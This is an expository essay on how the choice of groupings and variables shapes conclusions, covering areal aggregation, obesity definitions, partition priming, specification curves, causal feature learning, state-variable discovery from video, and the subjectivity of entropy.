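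The scale effect arises because merging areas averages away the differences inside them. If two variables share a broad regional pattern and differ mostly in local detail, merging removes that detail and raises their correlation. The sociologist William Robinson found an extreme case in 1950 in data from the 1930 US census. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the nine census divisions.

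Correlations don't always rise when areas are merged, though. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* describes tests on artificial data, some of which used the map of Iowa and the same starting correlation as Openshaw and Taylor. For one pair of variables, the average correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.22 when the 99 counties were merged into 10 areas, and correlations on individual maps ranged from −0.76 to 0.90. The result depended on how the values were arranged in space, and the usual measure of how similar neighbouring areas are wasn't enough to predict it.

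Some of the spread comes from the small number of points rather than from geography. With only six points, two unrelated variables will give a correlation beyond ±0.81 about 5% of the time. *S-maup* (2018) presents a statistical test for sensitivity to the choice of areas. It cites three earlier studies, including Openshaw and Taylor's, that found correlations more sensitive to that choice when the areas were larger and fewer. Having fewer areas would by itself produce some of that extra sensitivity.

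Simple averages can also change with the grouping. Wong reports that 69% of the residents of Washington, D.C. were non-white in the 2000 census. Averaging the percentages for its census tracts gives 72%, while averaging those for its zip codes gives 56%. These averages give every area equal weight, whatever its population. Weighting each area by its population would give 69% for any grouping, but correlations have no simple correction like this.

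### Merging that reverses a trend

Suppose a town has six neighbourhoods with equal populations, arranged in two rows, with A, B and C above D, E and F. The figures are average income in thousands of pounds and the percentage of residents who are ill.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | A: income 21, ill 8% | B: income 25, ill 2% | C: income 23, ill 10% |
| Bottom row | D: income 22, ill 9% | E: income 26, ill 3% | F: income 27, ill 4% |

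Across six neighbourhoods, the richer ones tend to have less illness, with a correlation of −0.79. The council then merges them into three districts, each made of two adjacent neighbourhoods.

| First map | Income | Ill | Second map | Income | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 23 | 5% | A and D | 21.5 | 8.5% |
| D and E | 24 | 6% | B and C | 24 | 6% |
| C and F | 25 | 7% | E and F | 26.5 | 3.5% |

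On the first map the correlation is 1, so richer districts have more illness. On the second it is −1, so they have less. Each district on the first map combines a poorer, sicker neighbourhood with a richer, healthier one. This hides the strong differences within districts and leaves only a weak trend in the opposite direction.

In the same census, Robinson found a correlation that changed sign when the data were grouped by state. Individuals born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate than those born in the United States (a correlation of 0.12), but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.53). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Inferring facts about individuals from facts about areas is called the ecological fallacy.

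Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, simulated data on a grid of 10,000 cells. One variable had a negative association with the outcome in single cells but a positive one in most of the maps that merged cells, and both associations were statistically significant. They also calculated the correlation between population density and the Democratic vote in 2020 within each US state. The correlation across congressional districts was close to −1 in Idaho and close to 1 in Minnesota and Louisiana. The Idaho figure is weaker evidence because the state has only two congressional districts, and any two points lie on a straight line. But correlations also varied greatly between states when the areas were counties, which politicians don't redraw before elections.

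Researchers disagree about the remedy. Wong suggests repeating the analysis on every available set of areas and reporting the range of results. Lee and colleagues think checking against a single alternative map offers little reassurance, since a third map could give a different answer. They prefer that researchers explain why one kind of area is right for the question, and treat repeated analysis as second best. Wong also mentions scholars who see no problem, because they think processes at different scales should give different results.

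The research question often determines whether to use one grouping or report results for several. A study of how members of Congress respond to their voters should use congressional districts, because the voters in a member's district are the ones who can remove that member. In a study of whether crowded surroundings affect how a person votes, it is more honest to report results for several area sizes, because nobody knows whether the surroundings that matter are a street or a county.

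### Two definitions of obesity

Doctors usually define obesity as a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, where BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. This definition puts a muscular athlete in the same group as someone of the same height and weight who has a lot of body fat. In *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (January 2025), a commission of 58 experts proposed a new definition, arguing that BMI can both underestimate and overestimate body fat and gives doctors too little information about an individual's health.

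The commission's procedure has two stages. The first confirms excess fat, and a person can meet it in any of these ways:

- a BMI in the obese range and a high value on at least one other measure, such as waist size or the ratio of waist to hips or to height;
- high values on at least two of those other measures, whatever the BMI;
- a direct measurement of body fat, for example with a scan;
- a BMI above 40, which doctors can accept without further checks.

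At the second stage, people are diagnosed with "clinical obesity", which the commission regards as a disease, if their excess fat is already impairing their organs or limiting their daily activities. Those without such problems have "preclinical obesity", which raises the risk of future illness.

Two hypothetical men are both 1.80 metres tall. The first weighs 100 kg, with a waist of 88 cm and hips of 102 cm. His BMI is 30.9, so he is obese by the old definition. But his waist is 0.49 of his height and 0.86 of his hips, below the commission's limits for men of 0.5 and 0.9, so he is not obese by the new one. The second weighs 88 kg, with a waist of 96 cm and hips of 104 cm. His BMI is only 27.2, but his waist is 0.53 of his height and 0.92 of his hips. Both ratios exceed the limits, so he is obese only by the new definition.

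The second kind of change is far more common. Lindsay Fourman and colleagues applied both definitions to about 301,000 American adults in a study published in October 2025. The share with obesity rose from 42.9% to 68.6%. About 78,000 people joined the category because of their waist and hip measurements, while fewer than 1% of those with a high BMI left it. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the rule that accepts two high measurements at any BMI. A definition that used the other measures only to confirm a high BMI would have left the total almost unchanged. (The participants were volunteers, so neither percentage is an estimate for the whole country.)

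Just over half of those with obesity under the new definition had the clinical form. Over the following years, people with clinical obesity were about six times as likely to develop diabetes, and about 2.7 times as likely to die, as people with neither obesity nor organ problems. People with preclinical obesity were about three times as likely to develop diabetes, but their death rate was not clearly higher. The split between clinical and preclinical obesity therefore separates people whom BMI groups together but whose risks are quite different.

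It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from measuring fat better, because people in the clinical group already have conditions, such as high blood pressure or heart failure, that make them more likely to die whatever they weigh. A fairer test would compare them with people who have the same conditions but no excess fat. Researchers could test the first stage separately by checking whether waist measurements improve a forecast that already uses BMI, age and sex.

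The new definition also changes what a diagnosis is useful for. *Global Commission proposes major overhaul of obesity diagnosis*, from The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology, reports that 75 medical organisations endorsed the proposal. The Endocrine Society decided not to co-sponsor it and suggests refinements in *Defining disease or delaying care* (2026) to make the definition more practical and fair. If an insurer paid for treatment only in clinical obesity, someone with preclinical obesity might have to become ill before treatment was covered. A grouping that identifies who is ill now could therefore work poorly for deciding whom to treat early.

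### Equal chances for different lists

A list of possible outcomes is also a grouping, and the choice of list can change people's probability estimates. Under the principle of insufficient reason, someone with no reason to favour any of K possibilities gives each a probability of 1/K. If a ball could be red, blue or green, the principle gives red a probability of 1/3 when all three colours are listed, but 1/2 when the list is "red" and "not red".

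Some quantities have no finest list, so making the list finer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, and nobody knows anything else about their sizes. Spreading belief evenly over the side length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is under 2 cm. But the volume is between 1 and 27 cm³, and a side under 2 cm means a volume under 8 cm³, so spreading belief evenly over the volume gives a probability of (8 − 1)/(27 − 1), or about 0.27. The answers differ even though side and volume group the cubes in the same way, since each determines the other.

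Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested whether wording alone could switch people from one list of possibilities to another. Some participants judged the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", which suggests two possibilities, either it will or it won't. Others judged the same event, worded as "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which suggests seven, one for each day.

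The experimenters asked about other events in the same two ways. In the table, the first wording brings to mind whether one event will happen, and the second brings to mind all the alternatives.

| Task | Result with first wording | Result with second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's temperature and two similar questions | 19% gave an equal share of the full list | 49% did |
| Whether the week's warmest day will be a weekday | median 0.69 | median 0.71 |
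| Whether an applicant, K.T., will be offered a job | median 0.40 | median 0.23 |
| Choosing between $10 and a bet on a share price | 23% took the bet | 11% took the bet |

No medians were reported for the Sunday group of questions. For the weekday question, the second wording should raise the answer instead of lowering it, because five of the seven days are weekdays and 5/7 is 0.71. The medians for the two wordings barely differed, but the means were 0.61 and 0.72.

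In the job question, participants knew that the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants and had read part of a recommendation letter describing K.T. as bright and hardworking, so the wording mattered even when people had some evidence. The bet paid $50 if General Motors' shares rose more than those of any other company in the 30-company Dow Jones index. If all 30 had equal chances, the bet was worth $1.67 on average, much less than the sure $10.

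These groups were small, and only 42 people answered the weekday question. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated the experiments with 603 Americans. The wording again affected answers about Sunday, a sports league, the warmest weekday and K.T., but less strongly than before. They found no consistent effect for the share-price question or the bet, so it is uncertain whether the wording changes what people do with their money. Letting people give a range doesn't remove the bias. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, participants' lower and upper estimates also depended on the list.

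These answers fit Fox and Clemen's idea, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. A simple version is

$$p(E)=\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,s(E),$$

where n is the number of possibilities listed, s(E) is the probability the evidence supports, and λ is the weight a person gives to equal shares. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the evidence gives a 30% chance that tomorrow will be warmer than 20 °C. If the list has three temperature ranges, the person says 0.4/3 + 0.6 × 0.3, or about 31%. If an analyst splits "above 20" into two ranges, making four, the person's answers for those two add up to 2 × 0.4/4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%.

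*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind to reduce the bias by asking yes-or-no questions and subtracting the stated probabilities. Suppose the evidence gives a 20% chance of a temperature below 10 °C and a 70% chance of one below 20 °C. With n = 2, the person says 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32% for "below 10" and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 62% for "below 20". Subtracting gives 30% for a temperature between 10 and 20 °C. The 0.2 from the equal shares cancels, leaving 0.6 times the 50% that the evidence gives for that interval.

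The analyst needs λ to recover the 50%. The same person, asked directly about "between 10 and 20", says 50%. That answer and the 32% for "below 10" add up to 82%, which is 20 points more than the 62% given for "below 20". In the model, the extra 20 points equal λ/2, so λ is 0.4. Dividing the 30% difference between the two "below" answers by 0.6 then gives 50%. Real answers contain noise, so an analyst would need more than three of them. A simpler check is to give two groups of people different lists and see how much their answers differ.

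### Running every defensible definition

Most studies involve several choices of definition. A researcher who has four ways to measure the cause, five ways to measure the effect and three sets of control variables can run 60 analyses, and might publish only one. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs all 60. Specification-curve analysis, developed by Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, does the same and then sorts the results from lowest to highest, with a chart underneath showing which choices produced each one. To judge whether the whole curve could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the data to break any link between cause and effect, rerun every analysis, repeat this many times, and compare the real curve with those from the shuffled data.

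Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used this method in 2019 to study digital technology and adolescent well-being. Earlier papers had reached opposite conclusions from the same public surveys. Orben and Przybylski analysed three surveys covering 355,358 young people. The last column gives the typical difference in well-being, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more technology use.

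| Survey | Possible analyses | Median association |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 603,979,752 | −0.032 |

They concluded that technology use accounts for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Wearing glasses had a more negative association with well-being than technology use did, and eating potatoes had one almost as negative.

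Almost all of the roughly 604 million possible analyses of the British survey come from the choice of which questions to average into a well-being score. Parents answered 25 questions about their child's well-being and the adolescents answered 24, and a researcher could average any selection of questions from either list. That makes (2²⁵ − 1) + (2²⁴ − 1), or about 50 million, possible scores. Each score can be used with 12 combinations of technology measure and control variables, which gives the total. Orben and Przybylski ran about 20,000 of these analyses. Most of the 604 million would be very similar, since two scores that share most of their questions usually give nearly the same result.

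Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues argued in 2020 that many of the analyses were not defensible. One objection was that the analyses combined social media, which might be the harmful part, with television and gaming. The median can then hide a result specific to social media. If 10 analyses of social media each gave −0.20 and 90 analyses of other technology each gave 0, the median would be 0. Twenge and colleagues also objected to pooling boys and girls, and to judging practical importance by the percentage of variation explained.

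Another objection concerned the control variables, which included how close adolescents felt to their parents. If social media damages that relationship, and the damage makes adolescents unhappy, controlling for closeness removes part of the harm from the estimate. But if a poor relationship makes adolescents both unhappy and more likely to go online, not controlling for closeness would exaggerate the harm. A survey taken at a single time can't show which is true.

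Orben and Przybylski defended their approach in a published reply and maintained that the associations were small. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues ran their own specification curves on the same surveys. They separated social media from other technology and girls from boys, and left out controls that social media might affect. For girls' use of social media, the median associations were roughly −0.1 to −0.2, several times larger than those of 2019. These are correlations, so they don't show that social media caused the unhappiness. The difference from the 2019 results does show that, even when researchers run thousands of analyses, the answer can depend on which ones they include.

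In 2021, Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad proposed a way to decide this. If two definitions are equally good measures of the same thing, both belong in the analysis. If one is clearly worse, or measures something else, including it only adds misleading results. When researchers can't tell which case applies, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend analysing the options separately instead of combining them in one curve. For the adolescents, this would mean one curve for social media and another for television, each with and without the disputed controls.

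## Searching for variables with algorithms

In a multiverse analysis, researchers still write every definition themselves. An algorithm can instead build variables from detailed data, such as the pixels of an image or the wind speed at hundreds of points on a map. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) introduced one such method, causal feature learning. Older methods pick the best variables from an existing list.

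### Grouping by prediction and by effect

Causal feature learning starts with a detailed input x and a detailed output y. It can group the inputs in two ways. The observational partition merges inputs that predict the same outputs:

$$x_1\sim x_2\quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(y\mid x_1)=P(y\mid x_2)\ \text{for every } y.$$

The causal partition merges inputs that have the same effects when someone sets them:

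$$x_1\sim x_2\quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x_1))=P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x_2))\ \text{for every } y.$$

Suppose half the rooms in a building have black heaters and half have white ones. The two kinds work equally well, but 80% of the rooms with black heaters are sunny, compared with 20% of those with white heaters. With the heater on, a sunny room is warm with probability 0.9 and a shady one with probability 0.7. With the heater off, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1.

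| Heater | Chance of a warm room, from records | Chance if someone installs and sets the heater in a random room |
|---|---|---|
| Black, on | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| White, on | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Black, off | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| White, off | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The observational partition has four blocks, because the colour is a clue to how sunny the room is. The causal partition has two blocks, "on" and "off".

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, prove that the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one. An exception needs two inputs that predict the same outputs but have different effects, which happens only if the probabilities have exactly the right values. If a sunny room with the heater off were warm with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, "black, off" and "white, on" would both predict a warm room with probability 0.74, but setting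 them would make the room warm with probability 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The predictions would no longer match if the 0.9 were 0.89 or 0.91. The exceptions have "measure zero", which means that drawing the probabilities at random from a continuous range would produce one with probability zero.

*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) points out that this is reassuring only if random draws are a fair guide to real systems. Engineers sometimes create such coincidences on purpose. A controller that turns up the heating just enough to offset cold weather makes the heating appear to have no effect on the room. Near-coincidences also cause trouble when data is limited. With 0.89 in the example, the two predictions are 0.732 and 0.74, and a researcher would need about 48,000 rooms of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

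Where the theorem holds, a researcher can find the observational blocks from existing records, run an experiment on one input from each block, and merge the blocks that give the same result. If 10,000 images fall into eight observational blocks, the researcher needs to test only eight images.

The method groups outputs too. Two outputs go in the same block if every input makes them equally likely.

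Chalupka and colleagues tried the method on 100 simulated neurons, half of which respond to images. A horizontal bar makes these neurons fire together in a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes them fire in a rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons fire in a separate rhythm half the time, whatever the image. The algorithm used experimental data on 10,000 images to sort the images into four classes (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, neither) and the responses into four matching ones. Sorting the responses by how similar they looked would have split each response class in two, according to whether the other neurons were firing in their rhythm.

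A second algorithm then divided the four-valued cause into two yes-or-no variables, one for each bar. The vertical bar can't count as a cause of the pulse, because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0 or 0.8, depending on whether it also has a horizontal bar. Almost no randomly chosen system can be divided like this, so a successful division suggests separate mechanisms.

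### Rediscovering El Niño

The first test on real data came in Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*. The input was a map of west-to-east winds over the equatorial Pacific, and the output was a map of sea surface temperatures in the same area. Each map was a grid of 9 by 55 numbers. The algorithm received 13,140 pairs of maps from 1979 to 2014 and no information about when El Niño or La Niña had occurred. It worked in four steps:

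1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map.
2. Sort the wind maps into four groups with similar predictions.
3. For each temperature map and each wind group, find the distance to the k-th most similar temperature map that occurred with that group. A short distance means that such temperatures are common with those winds.
4. Sort the temperature maps into four groups with similar lists of distances.

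In the first step, the network predicts only the average temperature for each wind pattern. If one pattern always gave 26 °C and another gave 24 °C or 28 °C with equal probability, the algorithm would merge them, although they count as different under the definition. Chalupka and colleagues accept this risk because estimating the full probabilities of such detailed maps is much harder.

They looked at the resulting groups and then named them. The winds are relative to the average, so "westerly" means more westerly than usual. Each row gives the approximate probability of each temperature state.

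| Wind state | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly along the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The El Niño state appeared only with unusually westerly winds along the equator, which climate scientists already associated with El Niño. To check the names, Chalupka and colleagues calculated how far each map's temperature was from normal in the region that the official definition uses. They counted a departure of 0.5 °C as mild and 1.5 °C as strong.

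| Temperature state | Maps past the mild threshold | Maps past the strong threshold |
|---|---|---|
| El Niño | about 75% | about 25% |
| La Niña | about 85% | about 50% |

The paper gives these values with its formal definition of precision. Elsewhere it puts the strong share above 50% for both states, about double the calculated figure for El Niño. Almost no maps in the Warm and Cold states passed the strong threshold, so the algorithm missed few strong episodes. The table doesn't show how many mild episodes it missed. The table also counts single weeks, while an official El Niño has to last for months.

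The 13,140 pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. There is one pair for each day, averaged over a week, so maps from consecutive days share six of their seven days of data. El Niño returns every three to seven years, so the whole record covers only about 5 to 12 cycles.

Chalupka and colleagues call the choice of four states "rather arbitrary", and they repeated the search with 2 to 16 states. Two or three states were too few to pick out El Niño and La Niña. With more than four, the match improved slowly as the algorithm split the groups it had already found into smaller ones. They also shuffled the data so that each wind map was paired with a temperature map from a random date. As expected, all four wind states then predicted almost the same temperatures, and no temperature state matched El Niño or La Niña.

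K-means, a standard clustering method that groups maps that look alike, never matched El Niño and La Niña as well as causal feature learning did, even with 16 groups. The most obvious differences between temperature maps are not the ones that go with differences in the wind. As an extreme example, suppose x and y each fall in either a low range or a high range, independently of each other. A plot of the data shows four clear clusters, but knowing x doesn't help predict y, so causal feature learning puts every x in one block.

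None of this establishes that the winds cause the temperatures, because the data is purely observational and the sea also affects the wind by changing the air pressure. The proof of the coarsening theorem assumes there is no such feedback, so the paper goes further than the theorem allows when it says that two wind patterns in the same state are "guaranteed" to have the same effect on the temperature state. To settle whether the winds are a cause, it suggests changing them in a detailed climate model and seeing whether El Niño becomes more likely.

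The paper also says that the theorem rules out mixtures like total cholesterol, but this holds only if the data include people with different ratios of LDL to HDL.

### Job training, newspapers and smoking

Social scientists often study continuous outcomes such as income. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) extends the theorem to these outcomes by dividing them into ranges. Two inputs then go in the same block if they give the same probability for every range. The researcher has to choose the ranges, which are themselves a grouping, and wide ones can hide real differences. If the only ranges are below and above £30,000, a course that raises incomes from £10,000 to £25,000 appears to have no effect.

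They applied the algorithm to a randomised trial of job training in the United States. It often put trained and untrained people under 20 in the same group, but separated older people by whether they had received training. An ordinary regression also showed that the training raised earnings more for older participants. Without random assignment, the same pattern could have appeared even if the training worked equally well at all ages, because the young people with the best prospects might have been more likely to skip it.

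Their second dataset came from an experiment that gave people free subscriptions to the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times*. In the original analysis, both newspapers seemed to make readers slightly more liberal, though neither effect was statistically significant. When Huang and colleagues replaced age, sex, voting history and other background variables with the algorithm's groups, the *Times* seemed to make its readers more conservative. The significance levels were similar, so the change of sign is weak evidence about how the newspapers affect readers, but it shows that automatic grouping can change a conclusion, as grouping by hand can.

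Kinney and Watson object that causal feature learning does not factor in what anyone wants. They illustrate this with invented probabilities of dying at different ages. The last column shows the expected utility of each choice for an imaginary person, based on how much that person values smoking and a long life.

| Choice | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
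| Smoke Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Smoke another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| Don't smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

Causal feature learning keeps the brands apart because their probabilities differ slightly, and it merges dying before 50 with dying after 90 because the two are equally likely under every choice. Kinney and Watson's version merges outcomes only if the person values them equally whatever they choose, so it keeps early and late deaths apart. It sorts choices into two blocks, the best ones and all the others, so it merges the brands.

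The partition's blocks depend on which choices are available. In this example, Marlboro is the best remaining choice for a smoker who can't quit, so the same rule would separate the brands.

Kinney and Watson also reanalysed the El Niño data for an imaginary person who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26 °C. The only wind pattern that stood out was an extreme version of the westerly one. They consider the objection that such a method only reproduces the interests people put into it, and reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. The objection is correct for outcomes, because the preferences alone determine how those are grouped. But the imaginary person didn't know which winds bring unwelcome temperatures, and the algorithm had to learn that from the data.

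### Counting the variables in a video

Other researchers have tried to find variables whose current values predict their future values, without dividing the data into causes and effects. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) looks for such variables in videos of nine physical systems. A frame of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours contains 49,152 numbers, but the state of a swinging pendulum can be described with only two, its angle and angular velocity. A single frame doesn't show the angular velocity.

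Their method therefore uses pairs of frames. A neural network learns to predict the next pair from the present one by first compressing the present pair into a much shorter list of numbers, such as 64. Each pair becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space, but the points lie on a surface with fewer dimensions. The method finds the number of dimensions by measuring how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet and multiplies it by 16 in a system with four variables. A second network then compresses the 64 numbers into as many variables as the surface has dimensions.

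A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, has 4 state variables. The program estimated 4.7, which Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, called "close enough", according to Columbia Engineering. The researchers round their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so 4.7 becomes 4 instead of 5. This rule uses knowledge of mechanics, although the researchers say in the paper that the method needs no prior knowledge of the physics.

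Columbia Engineering's *How the AI Program Works* reports 8 variables for an air dancer (a fabric figure that a fan keeps waving), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. Nobody knows the correct numbers. *LyTimeT* (2025) tests a later method on videos of the same three kinds of system, but can still assess only the quality of its representations because there are no known variables to compare them with. The problem is smaller for the four systems that, according to the paper's *Appendix*, the researchers simulated.

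Chen and colleagues stress that the variables are not unique, and suggest that kinetic and potential energy could replace a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. But the two pairs don't divide the pendulum's states into the same blocks. A pendulum on its way up can have the same two energies as one on its way down, even though the first is slowing down and the second is speeding up. So having the right number of variables doesn't guarantee that they are closed.

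Another weakness of the program's own variables was that they often jumped from one frame to the next, so nobody could use calculus on them. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, added a penalty for jumps, and a second constraint to stop the penalty from squashing all the data into one small region. They used the new variables to estimate how fast each system naturally oscillates. The estimate was 5% too low for a simple pendulum and 19% too high for a weight on a spring. Huang and colleagues describe such results as an initial guide that needs further checking. They also found three variables for a fluid flowing past a cylinder, which agrees with earlier mathematical work and would have been impossible if they had rounded to an even number.

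*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) estimates the number of variables from the information that past frames share with future ones. It gets about 2 for the single pendulum and 4 for the double pendulum, though the single-pendulum estimate rises towards 3 at some settings.

*Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) notes that all the single-pendulum videos in Chen's collection show a pendulum with the same physical parameters. No method could discover from those videos that a pendulum's length affects how fast it swings.

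### Keeping information about distant parts

In 2018 Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel proposed a way to find variables that describe a large system's behaviour over long distances, which physicists often want. Their method takes a small region, ignores a buffer zone around it, and looks for a short summary of the region that shares as much information as possible with everything beyond the buffer. The buffer keeps the summary from filling up with details that matter only nearby.

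The best summary may not be obvious from the individual parts. Suppose a material made of paired cells is equally likely to be in either of two phases. In the first phase, the cells in each pair are both hot or both cold, and in the second, one is hot and the other cold. Each pair is otherwise random. The table shows how many bits of information different yes-or-no summaries of one pair share with a distant pair.

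| Summary of the pair | Bits shared with a distant pair |
|---|---|
| Is the first cell hot? | 0 |
| Is the second cell hot? | 0 |
| Are both cells hot? | 0.31 |
| Do the cells match? | 1 |

Koch-Janusz and Ringel used neural networks to search for such summaries. For a standard model of a magnet, the search found the overall magnetisation of each region, a variable physicists had used for decades. In a harder test, on a model in which dominoes cover a grid without gaps or overlaps, it found a quantity resembling an electric field. Theorists had already identified this as the right large-scale variable, although the individual dominoes don't suggest it.

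In 2020 Patrick Lenggenhager and colleagues showed that if a summary keeps all the information about distant parts of the system, the coarse model gains no new long-range interactions and stays simple. In 2021 Doruk Efe Gökmen and colleagues made the search much faster with newer ways to estimate mutual information.

The method resembles the information bottleneck, with the distant surroundings as the target, so its summary may leave out detail needed for local predictions.

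### When a search can fit anything

Suppose the four-cell box visits each of its 16 microstates once, and someone tosses a coin after each visit. A search that can use any grouping to predict the tosses will put the microstates followed by heads in one block and the rest in another. This grouping matches all 16 tosses, but it will predict only about half of the next 16 correctly. The search would have found a perfect fit for any sequence of tosses, so the fit is not evidence that the grouping can predict new ones.

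Now suppose the search can only set a threshold on the total number of hot cells and forecast heads on one side of it and tails on the other. This allows 10 sets of forecasts, including "always heads" and "always tails", out of a possible 65,536. Coin tosses would match one of them perfectly about once in 6,600 attempts, so a perfect fit would be worth investigating.

Adding interventions doesn't remove the problem. Researchers often test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm, using a version of the consistency condition for causal models. A map translates the network's internal numbers into the algorithm's variables. The researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the value of one variable from the second run into the first, and translate the result back into internal numbers. The test counts as a success if the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

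Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, every network passes this test perfectly for every algorithm that solves the same task. The proof's main conditions are that the network's internal numbers keep all the information about the input and can still lead to any output. The map can then perform the computation that researchers credit to the network, working like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the internal numbers, computes what the algorithm would do, and selects internal numbers that make the network give that answer.

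The experiments showed that computers can find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue it with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested models of four sizes, and only the two larger ones learned the task. With flexible maps, all four scored 100% before training, when their internal settings were still random.

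Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the internal numbers, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The theorem doesn't apply if the search is limited to these maps, but this limit assumes that the network stores information in a linear form, and some networks store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how flexible a map should be, but testing the map on unfamiliar cases helps. The flexible maps scored badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training.

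## Whether one choice of variables is objectively right

Chemists who can separate two kinds of argon calculate a different entropy of mixing from chemists who can't, even if the molecules move in the same way. Jaynes thought that entropy in general depends on the experimenter in a similar way. In a 1965 paper he called it an "anthropomorphic" concept, a phrase he credited to the physicist Eugene Wigner. In his example, one experimenter describes a crystal of Rochelle salt by its temperature and pressure. Another shears it, measures its electric polarisation, and describes it by temperature, strain and polarisation. Each description has its own entropy function, so Jaynes thought it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy without first naming the variables.

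Jaynes also held that entropy measures uncertainty. On this view, a probability is a degree of belief, and the entropy of a gas is how uncertain a well-informed observer should be about its microstate. The two claims are separate, and most objections are to the second.

The philosopher David Albert asks why our ignorance should make milk dissolve in coffee. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, point out that he objects to beliefs playing any role in the explanation, rather than to their differing between people. An ice cube in a warm drink melts just as fast for a physicist as for a child who has never heard of molecules.

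A defender of Jaynes can answer that the molecules melt the ice, and that uncertainty explains only the forecast that it will melt. An observer who knows only the temperature has good reason to make that forecast.

Shalizi and Moore accept part of each side. The readings an observer starts with depend on the observer, but whether those readings predict their own future, and how to refine them if they don't, depends on the system. Two observers who start with different readings can therefore end up with different blocks without either being wrong.

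### Entropy that falls when someone looks

Shalizi (2004), in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, has a more technical objection to treating entropy as uncertainty. It starts from three assumptions:

1. The microscopic laws are reversible, so two different microstates never turn into the same one.
2. The observer learns from measurements by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.
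3. Entropy is the observer's uncertainty about the microstate.

The problem is that, under the third assumption, merely observing a system can lower its entropy. The three-bit register that displays its first bit and rotates by one place at each step is an example. Before anyone looks, it has eight equally likely states, so its entropy is 3 bits. The first display leaves four possible states, which reduces the entropy to 2 bits. The rotation changes the states but there are still four of them, so the entropy stays the same. The second display leaves two states, and the third leaves one, with an entropy of 0.

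In general, reversible motion leaves the uncertainty unchanged, and a measurement lowers it on average unless the reading is pure noise. If entropy were this uncertainty, the entropy of a cup of coffee would tend to fall as long as someone kept measuring it, contrary to the second law.

Jaynes gave a derivation that avoids this result. He starts with the probabilities that have the highest entropy among all those that fit the present measurement. He then evolves them under the laws of motion, which doesn't change their entropy, and calculates the new average of the measured quantity. Finally, he chooses the highest-entropy probabilities that fit this new average. The evolved probabilities also fit it, so the new entropy can't be lower than the old.

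Shalizi replies that this procedure throws away the first measurement. An observer who keeps both measurements has fewer candidates to choose from, and the entropy then can't rise above its starting value. Jaynes himself kept the history when he discussed the spin echo, an experiment in which atomic nuclei fall out of step and a radio pulse brings them back into step. Their present magnetisation alone doesn't show that they will realign.

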